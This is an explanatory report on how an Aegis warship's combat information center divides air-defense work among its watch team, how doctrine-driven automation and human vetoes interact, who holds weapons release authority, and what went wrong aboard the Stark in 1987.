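# Division of labor in the Aegis combat information center team

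## The combat information center and its watch team

The combat information center (CIC) is the compartment in a warship where the crew gathers data from the ship's sensors and controls its weapons. Reggia and Jessee (2020), in *Building the Combat Information Center of the Future*, call it the tactical command center of most US Navy ships. The room is dim and windowless, and the people on watch learn what is happening outside from screens, headsets and each other. On cruisers and destroyers with Aegis, a system that joins radar, computers and missiles, the watch team can carry out an air-defense engagement step by step or leave much of it to the computers.

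Air-defense teams have little time to act, and it is dangerous both to miss a real threat and to fire on a harmless aircraft. In 1987 the frigate Stark failed to defend itself against two Exocet missiles and nearly sank. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) cites both events as signs that the Navy's air-defense teams needed improvement.

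The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, a set of undated lesson sheets for junior officers, divides the work of any CIC into five parts: gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and passing on information. Evaluating means weighing all available information to reach a decision, which CIC may then recommend to the ship's command. The sheets are probably at least twenty years old, since they treat the F-14, which the Navy retired in 2006, as a current carrier fighter.

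### The parts of Aegis

The first Aegis ship, a cruiser, deployed in 1983 (Young, 1992, *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*). Young counted 29 subsystems in the version then in production, seven of which made up the Aegis Weapon System itself. *Naval Theater Ballistic Missile Defense (TBMD)* (Brintzinghoffer, 1996) outlines the few that matter for understanding the team.

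The SPY-1 radar searches in three dimensions and follows the objects it detects. It sends its data to the command-and-decision computers, which keep a track for each object, a running record of its position, course, speed, altitude and identity. These computers also receive tracks from other ships and aircraft over radio data links and match them with the ship's own. Operators can enter doctrine statements into the computers, which are rules for handling tracks that meet set conditions. A separate display system shows the tracks on large screens for the senior officers, on automated status boards and on the operators' consoles.

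The weapons control system handles the shooting. After someone orders an engagement, it calculates whether a missile can reach the target, schedules the shot and sends commands to the vertical launcher. It uses the SPY-1 radar to steer the missile through the middle of its flight. For the last part, it assigns a second radar with a narrower beam to illuminate the target so that the missile can home in on the reflection. Brintzinghoffer's outline dates from the 1990s, and TWZ's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System* shows that the system has become much more capable since it first entered service.

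### The posts

Public knowledge of who does what in CIC comes mostly from training texts and occupational standards, the Navy's lists of tasks for each enlisted specialty. These describe the duties the Navy assigns, but not whether an operator on a difficult watch performs them, speaks up when a superior is wrong, or also does a neighbor's job. Calfee and Rowe came somewhat closer to practice with a computer simulation of an 11-person air-defense team on an Aegis cruiser, which they based on interviews with five specialists with five to fifteen years' experience. The simulation still relies on specialists' accounts of the work rather than records of a real watch.

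Titles also vary by ship and by decade. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, an older textbook, assigns general supervision of CIC during battle to an "evaluator", a job that now belongs largely to the tactical action officer. Older documents use "anti-air warfare coordinator" for the air-defense coordinator, and the abbreviation AAWC remains in use.

The commanding officer (CO) is the captain and is responsible for everything the ship does. No rule requires the captain to stay in one place, so he or she may be in CIC, on the bridge or asleep when an aircraft appears. In CIC, the captain and the tactical action officer (TAO) each have a display station, and the captain can also follow events on the large screens.

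The tactical action officer (TAO) is the officer on watch who directs the ship in combat on the captain's behalf. The TAO monitors the whole air, surface and undersea picture and makes the main evaluation of it. The TAO also decides how to use the ship's weapons and sensors, gives orders to the rest of the team, and keeps the captain and the bridge informed. According to the U.S. Navy's sheet on CIC, the captain designates each TAO in writing and usually grants them weapons release authority, the power to order a weapon fired.

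The air-defense coordinator works under the TAO and handles only the air picture. According to Calfee and Rowe, this officer directs the detection and classification of aircraft around the ship and manages their identification. The coordinator receives reports from most of the console operators, resolves doubtful cases or refers them up the chain, and recommends engagements to the TAO. In Calfee and Rowe's description, a cruiser that runs air defense for a group of ships also has a second TAO and a second coordinator who work for the group, plus a "Red Crown" operator who monitors friendly aircraft.

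The people at the remaining posts each work with a narrower part of the evidence. The table draws on Calfee and Rowe and on the Navy's training sheets and standards. The last column shows who usually listens to each post, which can differ between ships.

| Post | What the operator sees | What the operator decides or does | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar system controller | SPY-1 detections and the state of the radar | How to set the radar; whether a detection looks real | Air-defense coordinator |
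| Electronic warfare supervisor | Radar signals from other ships and aircraft, by direction and type | What kind of transmitter a signal comes from and which track it fits; starts countermeasures on orders | TAO, at once if the signal suggests a threat |
| Identification supervisor (IDS) | Replies to electronic identification queries, and each track's behavior | What identity to enter or propose; sends radio queries and warnings when told to | Air-defense coordinator |
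| Tactical information coordinator (TIC) | Tracks that arrive over the data links | Whether two ships' tracks are the same object | Air-defense coordinator, and operators in other ships |
| Missile system supervisor | Missiles available and engagements under way | Fires missiles and the close-in gun on orders | Air-defense coordinator and TAO |
| Combat systems coordinator | Faults in radars, computers and weapons | What to repair or work around first | TAO |

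The CIC watch officer supervises the operators, logs and equipment, and sends information to the bridge. The officer of the deck, who is in charge of the ship's movement, receives CIC's course and speed recommendations there and can report back what the lookouts see. Unlike CIC, the bridge has a direct view of the sky, but that view is of little use against an aircraft 40 miles away.

Much of this work falls to junior people. The U.S. Navy's *Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026), the standard for the sailors who run surveillance radars and maintain CIC's displays, lists tracking air contacts, verifying electronic identification and resolving identity conflicts at pay grade E-4, a petty officer third class. It lists managing the engagement of air targets at E-7, a chief petty officer. The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman (AEGIS) (FCA)* (2025), the standard for the specialists who operate and repair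 Aegis, lists engaging air targets with anti-air weapons at E-4 and supervising combat systems watch teams at E-5. The person who operates the firing control, acting on an officer's order, may therefore be one of the least senior people in the room.

The sources differ on who decides an aircraft's identity. In the simulation, only the TAOs and air-defense coordinators classify contacts. The standard for operations specialists lists both classifying contacts and recommending classifications at E-4, while the standard for fire controlmen lists both at E-6. Operators probably classify routine contacts themselves and officers decide the doubtful ones, but none of these documents specifies that division.

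### Conditions of readiness

How many of these posts have a person to themselves depends on the ship's condition of readiness. Knowt's *Comprehensive Naval Warfare Notes*, anonymous student notes and so a weak source, define four levels:

- Condition I, or general quarters: the crew fills every battle station.
- Condition II: the crew fills battle stations for one kind of warfare, such as anti-submarine.
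- Condition III: a wartime steaming watch, which a ship can keep up day after day.
- Condition IV: peacetime cruising with minimal watch teams.

The level also changes who is in charge. According to the U.S. Navy's lesson sheet, the CIC watch officer runs the room during peacetime steaming, and the TAO does so during wartime steaming and at general quarters. Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, reports that 10 to 20 sailors are on watch in CIC at any time.

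Below general quarters, one person may hold two posts. This practice dates back at least to the 1940s, when United States Fleet's *Radar Bulletin No. 6 (RADSIX) CIC Manual* advised ships to combine duties in condition III as their numbers required. Moving to a higher level of readiness is difficult because people take over consoles in the middle of events and have to learn the situation from those they relieve. A watch bill, the roster of who holds which post, therefore applies only to one ship at one level of readiness.

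Long watches in condition III also tire people. Calfee and Rowe simulated a team of rested novices led by an exhausted expert and a team of exhausted experts led by a rested novice. The rested novices' team did better on every measure except the time to first radar detection. Calfee and Rowe infer that the state of the team matters more than the state of its commander. This result deserves some caution because they programmed fatigue to slow the simulated operators and raise their error rates, and they based the size of these effects on interviews.

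### Voice circuits and console entries

Information moves through CIC in two ways. People talk, and people press buttons that change what the computers hold.

The traditional voice network is the sound-powered telephone, which runs on current generated by the speaker's voice and needs no ship's power. In the U.S. Navy's sheets, the JA circuit is the captain's battle circuit, which carries orders to vital stations and recommendations back, and the JL circuit connects the lookouts with the bridge and CIC. For air warfare, the companion sheet in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training* adds 2JS, which connects all the tactical consoles and can include the TAO, and 81JS, which is for intercepted signals and the threats they may indicate. Some ships have a newer system that combines these telephones with dial phones and intercoms. Radio connects the ship with aircraft and other ships.

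A retired cruiser captain told Ziezulewicz that everyone wears a headset, typically with a different circuit in each ear. A spoken report can reach a dozen people at once and still miss the person in the next chair, who may be on a different circuit or listening to the circuit in the other ear. The speaker may never find out that the person missed it.

When an operator changes a track's identity at a console, the new symbol appears on other screens without anyone having to speak, but a busy colleague may not notice the change or know the reason for it. The effect can extend beyond the ship. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that a unit can force an identity onto a track over Link 16, a data link between ships and aircraft, even if another unit disagrees.

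### Identification friend or foe

In identification friend or foe (IFF), the ship transmits a radio query, a transponder in the aircraft automatically sends a coded reply, and the reply appears beside the radar contact on the operator's screen. The types of query are called modes. Modes 1 and 2 are military. Both military and civilian aircraft use mode 3, which returns a four-digit code for air traffic control. Mode C returns altitude. Mode 4 and its replacement, mode 5, use encryption, so a valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

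A mode 2 reply therefore suggests a military aircraft but does not show whose it is, and a mode 3 reply could equally come from an airliner or a fighter. The lack of a reply is even less informative because, according to the U.S. Navy's air-warfare sheet, an aircraft that does not respond may be neutral, hostile, or a friend with a broken transponder. Operators must also match each reply to a track by direction and distance. If two aircraft are close together in the same direction, or the operator has selected the wrong spot, one aircraft's code can be attached to the other.

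### One track from detection to firing

Suppose an Aegis destroyer is patrolling a gulf in condition III, with the TAO in CIC and the captain in their cabin. An aircraft takes off from an airfield 90 nautical miles away that both airliners and fighters use, and flies toward the ship at 450 knots. At that speed, it will arrive in twelve minutes. The example is invented, but the order of events follows the three phases in Calfee and Rowe: detection and reporting, classification, and action.

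The SPY-1 radar detects an aircraft at 90 miles, and the command-and-decision computers open a track, number 4127, with the identity "unknown". The track appears on the consoles without a voice report. The radar system controller checks that it behaves like an aircraft and not like clutter, then reports it by voice. The tactical information coordinator looks for a matching track from another ship and, if there is one, joins the two with a console entry so that both ships use the same number for the object.

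**Identification, 80 to 30 miles.** The identification supervisor "hooks" the track (selects it on the console to bring up its data) and sends an IFF query by button. The aircraft returns a mode 3 reply but no encrypted one. The electronic warfare supervisor reports by voice that there is no radar signal from that direction. The identification supervisor compares the track with known air routes, finds it a few miles off the nearest, and tells the air-defense coordinator that it may be commercial, though nobody in the chain has conclusive evidence.

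The team's expectations can decide how it labels an aircraft. Calfee and Rowe model the judgment as a weighted sum of six factors: closing course, speed, altitude, electronic signals, place of origin and IFF mode. They set the cut-off scores using advice from their experts and actual naval usage, and these scores fall as the general threat level rises. An aircraft that scores 460 is neutral at threat level white, suspect at yellow and hostile at red. The weights also change with the threat level, so in the model an aircraft can go from neutral to hostile without changing its behavior.

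**Query and recommendation, 30 to 20 miles.** With four minutes remaining, the coordinator orders the identification supervisor to radio the aircraft and ask its intentions. The aircraft does not answer and begins to descend. The coordinator reports this to the TAO by voice. Calfee and Rowe give 30 miles for queries and 20 for warnings as one possible setting.

The TAO now has several things to do at once by voice, including calling the captain and having the bridge turn the ship to a better heading. If a fighter is near, the TAO can have the air intercept controller, an operations specialist who directs aircraft by radio, send it to look. At 20 miles the identification supervisor transmits another warning and again gets no reply. The coordinator changes the track's identity to hostile at the console and verbally recommends engagement, giving the track number.

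**Decision, 20 to 16 miles.** Two minutes and forty seconds remain. Specialists interviewed by Calfee and Rowe thought an aggressive decision-maker would take up to 10 seconds to decide and a cautious one up to 30, in which time this aircraft covers almost four miles. The TAO can ask the captain if the captain has reached CIC or a telephone, and otherwise decides alone, within whatever release authority the captain has granted.

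At about 15 miles, the TAO gives the firing order aloud with the track number. The air-defense coordinator or the missile system supervisor, depending on the ship, selects that track and enters the engagement order by button. This step is delicate because one person selects the target from a number another person has spoken. Calfee and Rowe note that Navy research after the Vincennes shootdown found people forgetting and confusing track numbers, and a wrong digit here sends the missile at a different aircraft. The weapons control system calculates the intercept and readies a missile, and the missile system supervisor fires it.

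From then on, the computers guide the missile while the operators watch two symbols converge. The weapons control system initially assesses whether the missile hit, and the missile system supervisor reports the outcome by voice. If track 4127 is still flying, the TAO must decide again whether to engage it, with less than two minutes left.

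## What the Aegis system does by itself and how operators can stop it

People made every decision in the engagement of track 4127, from the identity entry to the firing order, but the Aegis computers can also open a track, classify it, calculate an intercept, select a weapon and launch a missile on their own. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, describes Aegis as the first system in the Navy capable of reacting fully automatically to an intense air attack. How much of this the computers do on a given watch depends on the rules the crew has entered, the mode it has chosen and the position of a key.

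Some of the automation runs continuously and causes little argument. For example, built-in tests check the equipment, and the system switches to a backup when a part fails. People argue about automating the last steps before launch.

### Control by doctrine

Crews set the automation through "control by doctrine". Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a Navy commander, takes the term from John Gersh's 1987 article *Doctrinal Automation in Naval Combat Systems*. Each doctrine statement that the crew enters is an if-then rule, and in Gersh's list the "if" part can test five kinds of information:

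- geometry: the track's range, bearing, altitude and position on a grid
- motion: its course and speed, whether it is inbound or outbound, and its closest point of approach, meaning how near it will pass if it holds its course
- identity
- IFF reply
- category: air, surface or subsurface

The "then" part specifies the action the computers take. Montgomery describes a mild action, classifying the track, and a drastic one, engaging it. An alert to an operator or a recommendation to engage would fall in between, since both leave the next step to a person. Operators also use doctrine to concentrate the SPY-1 radar's search on the sectors where they expect a threat.

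Here is an invented statement in plain logic:

```
IF    category is air
AND   range is 20 nautical miles or less, and altitude is below 15,000 feet
AND   speed is above 400 knots, inbound, passing within 3 miles of the ship
AND   identity is unknown or hostile
AND   there is no valid encrypted IFF reply
THEN  engage
```

Two tracks show how it works. Track 4127 is the aircraft from the earlier example, before anyone has labeled it hostile. Track 4131 is a Navy fighter returning to a carrier along the same path.

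| Test | Track 4127 | Track 4131 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Air | Air |
| Range and altitude | 20 miles, 12,000 feet | 20 miles, 12,000 feet |
| Motion | 450 knots, inbound, will pass within 1 mile | 450 knots, inbound, will pass within 1 mile |
| Identity | Unknown | Friend |
| IFF reply | Mode 3 only | Valid mode 5 |
| Result | Engage | No action |

At 21 miles neither track meets the conditions. Eight seconds later track 4127 does, only because the aircraft has come a mile closer. The statement tests for an encrypted military reply, which an airliner cannot give, and has no separate test for airliners, so an airliner descending toward a nearby airport could also match it.

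Suppose next that the fighter's transponder fails, so the identification supervisor gets no reply and changes track 4131 from friend to unknown. The fighter now meets all five conditions. While an engagement statement is active, an identity entry helps determine whether the system fires, though the operator who makes the entry may have no authority to order anyone to fire. If the ship accepts identities over its data links, the entry could also come from another ship.

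A ship has more than one statement active, and several can apply to the same track. Some operators Montgomery interviewed did not fully understand how the statements interact, which is one reason some of them distrust automatic operation.

### From manual to automatic

Public accounts describe the engagement modes only in general terms, and their vocabulary varies. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes, though in a passage on electronic countermeasures, not missiles. Policy writers more often describe a human as "in the loop" if the system needs that person to act before it continues, or "on the loop" if the person watches and can interrupt. It helps to compare the modes by what the system does if nobody acts.

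In **manual** mode, a person selects the track and orders the engagement, as in the earlier example, and the ship fires no missile if nobody acts. Even in this mode, computers are necessary. Young notes that radar-directed anti-air weapons had already made purely manual control impossible, because only computers could run the feedback loops between radar and missile.

In **semiautomatic** operation, the computers match the track to a doctrine statement, work out how to hit the target and select a weapon, then wait for a person to permit the shot. As in manual operation, nothing fires if nobody acts, but here the person starts with a proposed engagement to accept or reject. According to Montgomery, the Navy uses Aegis this way, and crews deliberately require a human decision before engagement, partly through how they write the doctrine statements.

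In automatic mode, when a track matches an engagement statement, the computers carry out the engagement through launch. People watch and can intervene, but if nobody acts, the missile fires. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that designers meant this mode for air or missile raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. He adds that Aegis can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

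Phalanx, the close-in gun on many Navy ships, works in a similar way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes an operator who normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a person can track and engage. Ships have used Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

A distracted team may let a missile hit the ship in semiautomatic mode, or let the ship hit a friendly aircraft in automatic mode. Which mode is safer therefore depends on the conditions. A crew that expects forty missiles and no friendly aircraft has good reason to choose automatic, but a crew near a busy air route does not.

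Because the crew writes the human break into individual statements, it could in principle let the computers engage very fast, very low tracks by themselves and require permission for all other tracks.

### The switch and the spoken orders

The fire inhibit switch is the most definite way for operators to stop a missile launch. Montgomery, citing Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, describes it as a keyed, analogue switch that enables or disables the vertical launcher. Because it acts on the launcher and not on the software, it blocks a launch whatever the doctrine statements contain.

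The switch cannot bring back a missile that has already left, and by Montgomery's description it would not stop the close-in gun. While the key is off, the ship also cannot defend itself with missiles. Montgomery opens with a fictional destroyer on a peacetime patrol, with the launcher disabled and Aegis set to require an operator's permission. The crew sounds the alarm less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit. Montgomery uses the story to argue for trusting the automation more. It is not evidence of how a real crew would perform, but turning the key and giving permission would take time on a real ship too.

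A physical stop also depends on people who understand the situation. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* recounts a mistaken launch, apparently from an aircraft carrier with a different missile system. A console operator assured a colleague that the event was "real world" without checking with the TAO. A junior fire controlman then went to the launcher and moved its arm/inhibit switches to "arm". The hardware worked as intended, but the fire controlman had heard jets preparing to launch on deck and thought the emergency sounded real.

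The other stops are orders, which one person must give and another must carry out. *Appendix A Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes*, part of a naval aviation textbook, defines "hold fire" as an emergency order to stop firing on a designated target, including the destruction of any missiles in flight. Unlike the switch, this order can still save an aircraft after a missile has been launched. The services' current code list is ALSSA Center's *Brevity* (2025), so the current definition may be worded differently.

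The words "break engage" suggest calling off one particular engagement. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy listed break engage, hold fire and cease fire as separate orders in its inquiry into the cruiser Gettysburg's 2024 friendly-fire shootdown. The article does not define the orders, and it is uncertain whether break engage also destroys a missile in flight.

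The Army makes similar distinctions on its air-defense screens. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a standard for display symbols, has separate symbols for cease engage, hold fire, cease fire and an automatic engagement on hold. Either an operator or the system can impose a hold-fire status on a track. These are not Aegis symbols, but they show why the order "stop" alone might be ambiguous, because the operator has to know which track it concerns and whether to let a missile in flight continue or destroy it.

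### Whether there is time for a veto

To stop an automatic shot, someone has to notice that it is wrong, decide to stop it, and get the order to the right console or switch. A veto works only if:

**time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit < time left before the shot is irreversible**

If the crew has only the fire inhibit switch, it must stop the shot before launch, but if it can destroy the missile in flight, it has until just before the missile reaches the target.

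In the track 4127 example, with the sample statement active in automatic mode, Aegis launches when the aircraft reaches 20 miles. All figures here are invented and assume constant speeds. The aircraft covers a mile every eight seconds. If the missile averages 2,000 knots, the two approach each other at 2,450 knots and meet about 29 seconds after launch. If a destruct command needs four seconds to take effect, the crew has about 25 seconds after launch to send it.

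Suppose the TAO needs 8 seconds to notice the mistake, 10 to decide and 5 to get the order through. The total is 23 seconds, and the aircraft survives with two seconds to spare. The 10 seconds is Calfee and Rowe's upper estimate for an aggressive decision-maker. Their estimate for a cautious one is 30 seconds, which would bring the total to 43, far too long to save the aircraft. Both estimates are for the decision to fire, and a decision to stop might be quicker or slower.

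If the TAO notices earlier, at 24 miles, that track 4127 is about to meet the statement's conditions, 32 seconds remain before launch and 57 before the last chance to destroy the missile. Even the cautious officer, who needs 43 seconds, then has time to destroy it. With only the switch, the officer would have to finish within the 32 seconds before launch, which the faster decision-maker could do but the cautious one could not. A warning that a track is about to match may therefore help an officer veto an engagement more than faster reactions after the launch would.

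A fast missile leaves much less time. A supersonic missile that skims the waves hits less than a minute after it crosses the radar horizon, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Raytheon’s Standard Missile Naval Defense Family (SM-1 to SM-6)*. One that appears at 15 miles, flying at 1,500 knots, will hit the ship in 36 seconds.

In semiautomatic mode, a team that takes 23 seconds to approve the shot launches when the missile is about five and a half miles away and intercepts it about three miles from the ship, which probably leaves no time for a second attempt. A team that takes 43 seconds never fires. In automatic mode, if the computers launch three seconds after detection, the intercept happens almost eight miles from the ship.

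In that same automatic engagement, however, the interceptor reaches its target about 17 seconds after detection, and the team can destroy the interceptor only until about 13 seconds after detection. The team still needs 23 seconds to veto the shot. If the track is really something else, perhaps a false radar contact or a friendly missile, the team cannot stop the shot unless it began to doubt the track before the radar detected it.

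A human veto is thus least likely to work during the attacks that justify automatic mode, so the protection has to come from the conditions in the statement. A statement that requires a speed of 1,500 knots just above the waves will match very few aircraft that carry people.

### Decisions made before the fight

A doctrine statement moves part of the decision to fire from the engagement to the time of writing, and from the officer on watch to whoever writes and activates the statement. In the normal sequence Montgomery describes, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the region before a deployment, and operators then write general statements and statements for particular threats. They should update these statements when the ship moves to another region.

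The U.S. Navy's standard for Aegis fire controlmen assigns much of the preparation to enlisted sailors. At pay grade E-4, it lists deriving requirements from air-defense intelligence, configuring Aegis to the captain's battle orders and carrying out pre-planned responses to those orders. At E-5, it lists supervising the system's transitions between conditions of readiness. Petty officers translate the captain's intentions into computer settings, and a mistake could go unnoticed until a track matches those settings.

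Suppose a crew wrote the sample statement for open ocean, where it expected no airliners below 15,000 feet. The ship then enters a gulf with an airport on its shore, and nobody revises the statement. An airliner descends toward the ship at 450 knots, and the computers engage it. This can happen even if every operator on watch entered correct data. The writer assumed that nothing innocent would fit the description, and whoever activated the statement accepted that this was still true in the gulf. The TAO on watch was left only to spot the exception, with perhaps 25 seconds to do so.

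According to Work, a person using a semi-autonomous weapon chooses the target or group of targets before activating it, while an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. Horowitz argues that autonomous weapons still involve human judgment, since a commander authorizes the system's use and an operator switches it to automatic.

Horowitz is right about responsibility, because identifiable people made those choices. However, they judged a description rather than the aircraft that later fitted it. Whether that is good enough depends on how well the description separates attackers from everything else in the area. A description of a supersonic missile at wave height may do this very well, but a description of an aircraft at 12,000 feet and 450 knots does it badly.

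### The Department of Defense directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on such weapons and replaced a 2012 version. As Horowitz summarizes the policy, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. This includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, so Aegis in automatic mode counts as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Montgomery classes Aegis as semi-autonomous when the human break is in place.

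The classification matters because senior Pentagon officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed platforms, such as ships, against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption covers networked defense as well as weapons aboard the ship under attack. It applies to "materiel targets", a term that clearly includes incoming missiles but less clearly includes aircraft with people inside.

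The exemption removes only the extra review. The policy still requires realistic testing and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires consoles to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

Readers of the directive disagree about whether it requires a human in the loop. Montgomery, writing about the 2012 version, reads its requirement for human judgment as a requirement for a human in or on the loop. Work, discussing the same version, rejects that reading. So does Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive and points out that it never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 wording supports Work and Horowitz. The break before an Aegis engagement is therefore the Navy's own practice, and nothing in the directive's general policy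 would prevent the Navy from relaxing it. In May 2025 Horowitz reported that the directive was still in force but that the Trump administration could revise or replace it.

The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions, but its general policy sets no minimum time that operators must have to do so. A ship could have a clear procedure for stopping an automatic engagement and still have too little time to use it, like the crew facing the sea-skimming missile, who had 13 seconds for a veto that took 23.

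## Who may release weapons: the captain and the tactical action officer

As long as the Navy requires a human decision before an Aegis engagement, someone aboard must have the authority to order it. The captain holds that authority and can share it with the tactical action officer (TAO). The general rules for sharing it are short and public, but a captain's instructions for a particular ship usually are not.

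Weapons release authority is distinct from the act of firing, which usually falls to a petty officer at a console, and from accountability for the result, including the result of a failure to fire. A captain can delegate the authority, and someone else nearly always fires the weapon, but the captain remains accountable for both.

### What the captain can delegate

Chapter 8 of U.S. Navy Regulations, *The Commanding Officer*, makes the captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute" unless a competent authority relieves the captain or the regulations provide otherwise. The captain may delegate authority to subordinates "for the execution of details", but under the same rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the captain remains responsible for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the whole command. The captain must also take "all necessary and appropriate action in self-defense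 of the command".

The Navy allows captains to delegate the decision to shoot at an aircraft. The Standard Organization and Regulations Manual, which the U.S. Navy (2012) issued for all its units, makes the tactical action officer (TAO) the captain's representative for the ship's tactical employment and defense. The TAO directs the use of weapons "when authorized by the commanding officer", and needs the same permission to order the officer of the deck to maneuver the ship. Standing the watch does not by itself give the TAO either authority. GlobalSpec's catalog entry *Standard Organization and Regulations of the U.S. Navy* (2017) lists a 2017 edition as the current one, so some of the wording may have changed.

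Under the manual, a TAO who is free to fire must still tell the captain immediately about any potential combat threat and report any departure from the captain's special orders.

The TAO also controls the automation. Under the manual, the combat systems coordinator enters the weapons doctrine and changes it at the TAO's direction. The captain is as accountable for a shot the computers fire in automatic mode as for one a petty officer fires by hand.

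A captain's battle orders are standing written instructions for how the watch should fight. A useful set would presumably tell the TAO which threats to engage without asking and when to wake the captain. Few battle orders are public, so outsiders can seldom check how much freedom a particular TAO has.

It is also unclear how much such documents help in a crisis. In a letter in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Comment and Discussion* (1988), an officer who had worked with battle orders, the TAO handbook and several other tactical manuals said naval aviation's standard manual was the better model for quick use under pressure.

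### When the captain is elsewhere

When in CIC, the captain can give the firing order personally or leave it to the TAO. The captain remains in command while on the bridge or asleep, but the TAO can then fire only within the authority the captain has already granted.

According to the U.S. Navy's manual, the executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, may direct the TAO in time of danger or emergency if the captain is not present. The executive officer may also take over from the TAO, must do so if he or she judges it necessary, and must promptly tell the captain.

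The officer of the deck has a narrower check on the TAO. If the TAO orders a maneuver that the officer of the deck thinks could put the ship in immediate danger, the officer of the deck must refuse and tell the captain at once. A TAO with release authority can order a missile fired without asking anyone, but cannot make the officer of the deck risk running the ship aground to give the close-in gun a clear shot.

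Some captains also appoint a command duty officer for a watch. This officer supervises the officer of the deck and can take command action in an emergency until the captain or executive officer arrives. The powers the manual lists for this post concern the bridge and do not include overruling the TAO.

### Where the post came from

The usual account traces the TAO post to October 1967, when Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-built Styx anti-ship missiles. The US Navy reportedly concluded that a ship might be lost in the time it took to find and brief the captain, so it gave an officer already in CIC the power to fight. The manual gives no reason for the post, so this account is better treated as naval tradition than as settled history.

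The reasoning is sound, though. A missile flying at 600 knots covers 20 miles in two minutes. The manual also requires a ship in condition III to be able to repel an urgent attack while the rest of the crew goes to general quarters. Someone on watch has to be able to order that defense, since the captain may still be on the way.

### The attack on the Stark

The frigate Stark had a qualified TAO on watch on 17 May 1987, when an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit it with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Stark did not have Aegis, but its captain and TAO divided authority in much the same way. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in redacted form under the Freedom of Information Act.

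The rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a ship may use force, allowed the Stark to defend itself before it was hit. According to Sharp's findings, they gave a commander the right and the responsibility to protect the ship against an actual or imminent attack, using necessary and proportional force. Ships were to ask a potentially hostile aircraft for its identity and intentions, then warn it and take further steps if it did not respond. One line read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Briefers had told the Stark's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

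The table combines the Navy's findings with an analysis in the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Stark Report*. Times are local and approximate.

| Time | The Iraqi aircraft | The Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 8:15 p.m. | Flies south over the northern gulf | The captain visits CIC and tells the TAO to watch the track closely |
| 8:55 to 8:58 | Comes within 70 miles | The captain, on the bridge, asks why CIC has no radar contact, then leaves for his cabin; an operator changes the radar's setting and finds the aircraft |
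| 9:03 | 43 miles away | An operator asks to send a radio warning; the TAO answers, "No, wait" |
| 9:04 | Continues toward the area | The executive officer enters CIC on routine business and waits to speak to the TAO |
| 9:05 | Turns toward the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody in CIC notices the turn |
| 9:07 | Fires the first missile at 22.5 miles | The TAO notices the turn, has an ensign call the captain and orders radio warnings |
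| 9:08 | Fires the second missile | The operator transmits two queries; a sailor goes to arm the launchers for chaff, a cloud of radar decoys |
| 9:09 | | Fire-control radar locks on to the aircraft; the first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The TAO, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, had assumed, wrongly but with some reason, that the aircraft would fly past harmlessly. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's analysis, Iraq had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American, and its aircraft flew over US warships every day. The fighter's radar gave a warning, but the crew judged it to be a search radar rather than one guiding a weapon, according to the Pentagon chronology reported by the Los Angeles Times (1987).

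The TAO could have taken several steps without deciding to kill anyone. He could have sent the warning at 9:03, turned the ship to give its weapons a clear view, armed the chaff launchers and locked the fire-control radar on to the aircraft, which the pilot would probably have noticed. Three days earlier, when an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the destroyer Coontz, the ship requested identification, turned broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed its chaff. That pilot never turned toward the Coontz, so the incident shows what a prepared watch could do, but not whether the same steps would have deterred the pilot who attacked the Stark.

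Nobody told the captain, Glenn Brindel, when CIC gained radar contact. The ensign called his cabin about nine minutes later and got no answer, then tried the bridge, but he was not there. The cabin was very close to CIC. A lieutenant stepping out of CIC after the first hit saw Brindel coming out of his cabin, and Brindel was in CIC before the second missile struck.

The executive officer had been in CIC for about five minutes by then. He had written authority to direct the TAO in an emergency and to relieve him if necessary, but the U.S. Navy's investigation found that he did nothing to learn the tactical situation and did not redirect the TAO. The ensign needed the weapons control console and had to ask him to get up from it.

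That ensign was both the CIC watch officer and the weapons control officer. The operator of a fire-control radar and the Phalanx gun had left for the toilet at 8:50 without telling the ensign or the TAO, and had not returned. Brindel believed the ship was in condition III at threat level yellow, while the TAO and the ensign believed it was at white, the lower level. The lookout's report of an inbound missile reached a telephone talker in CIC but not the TAO.

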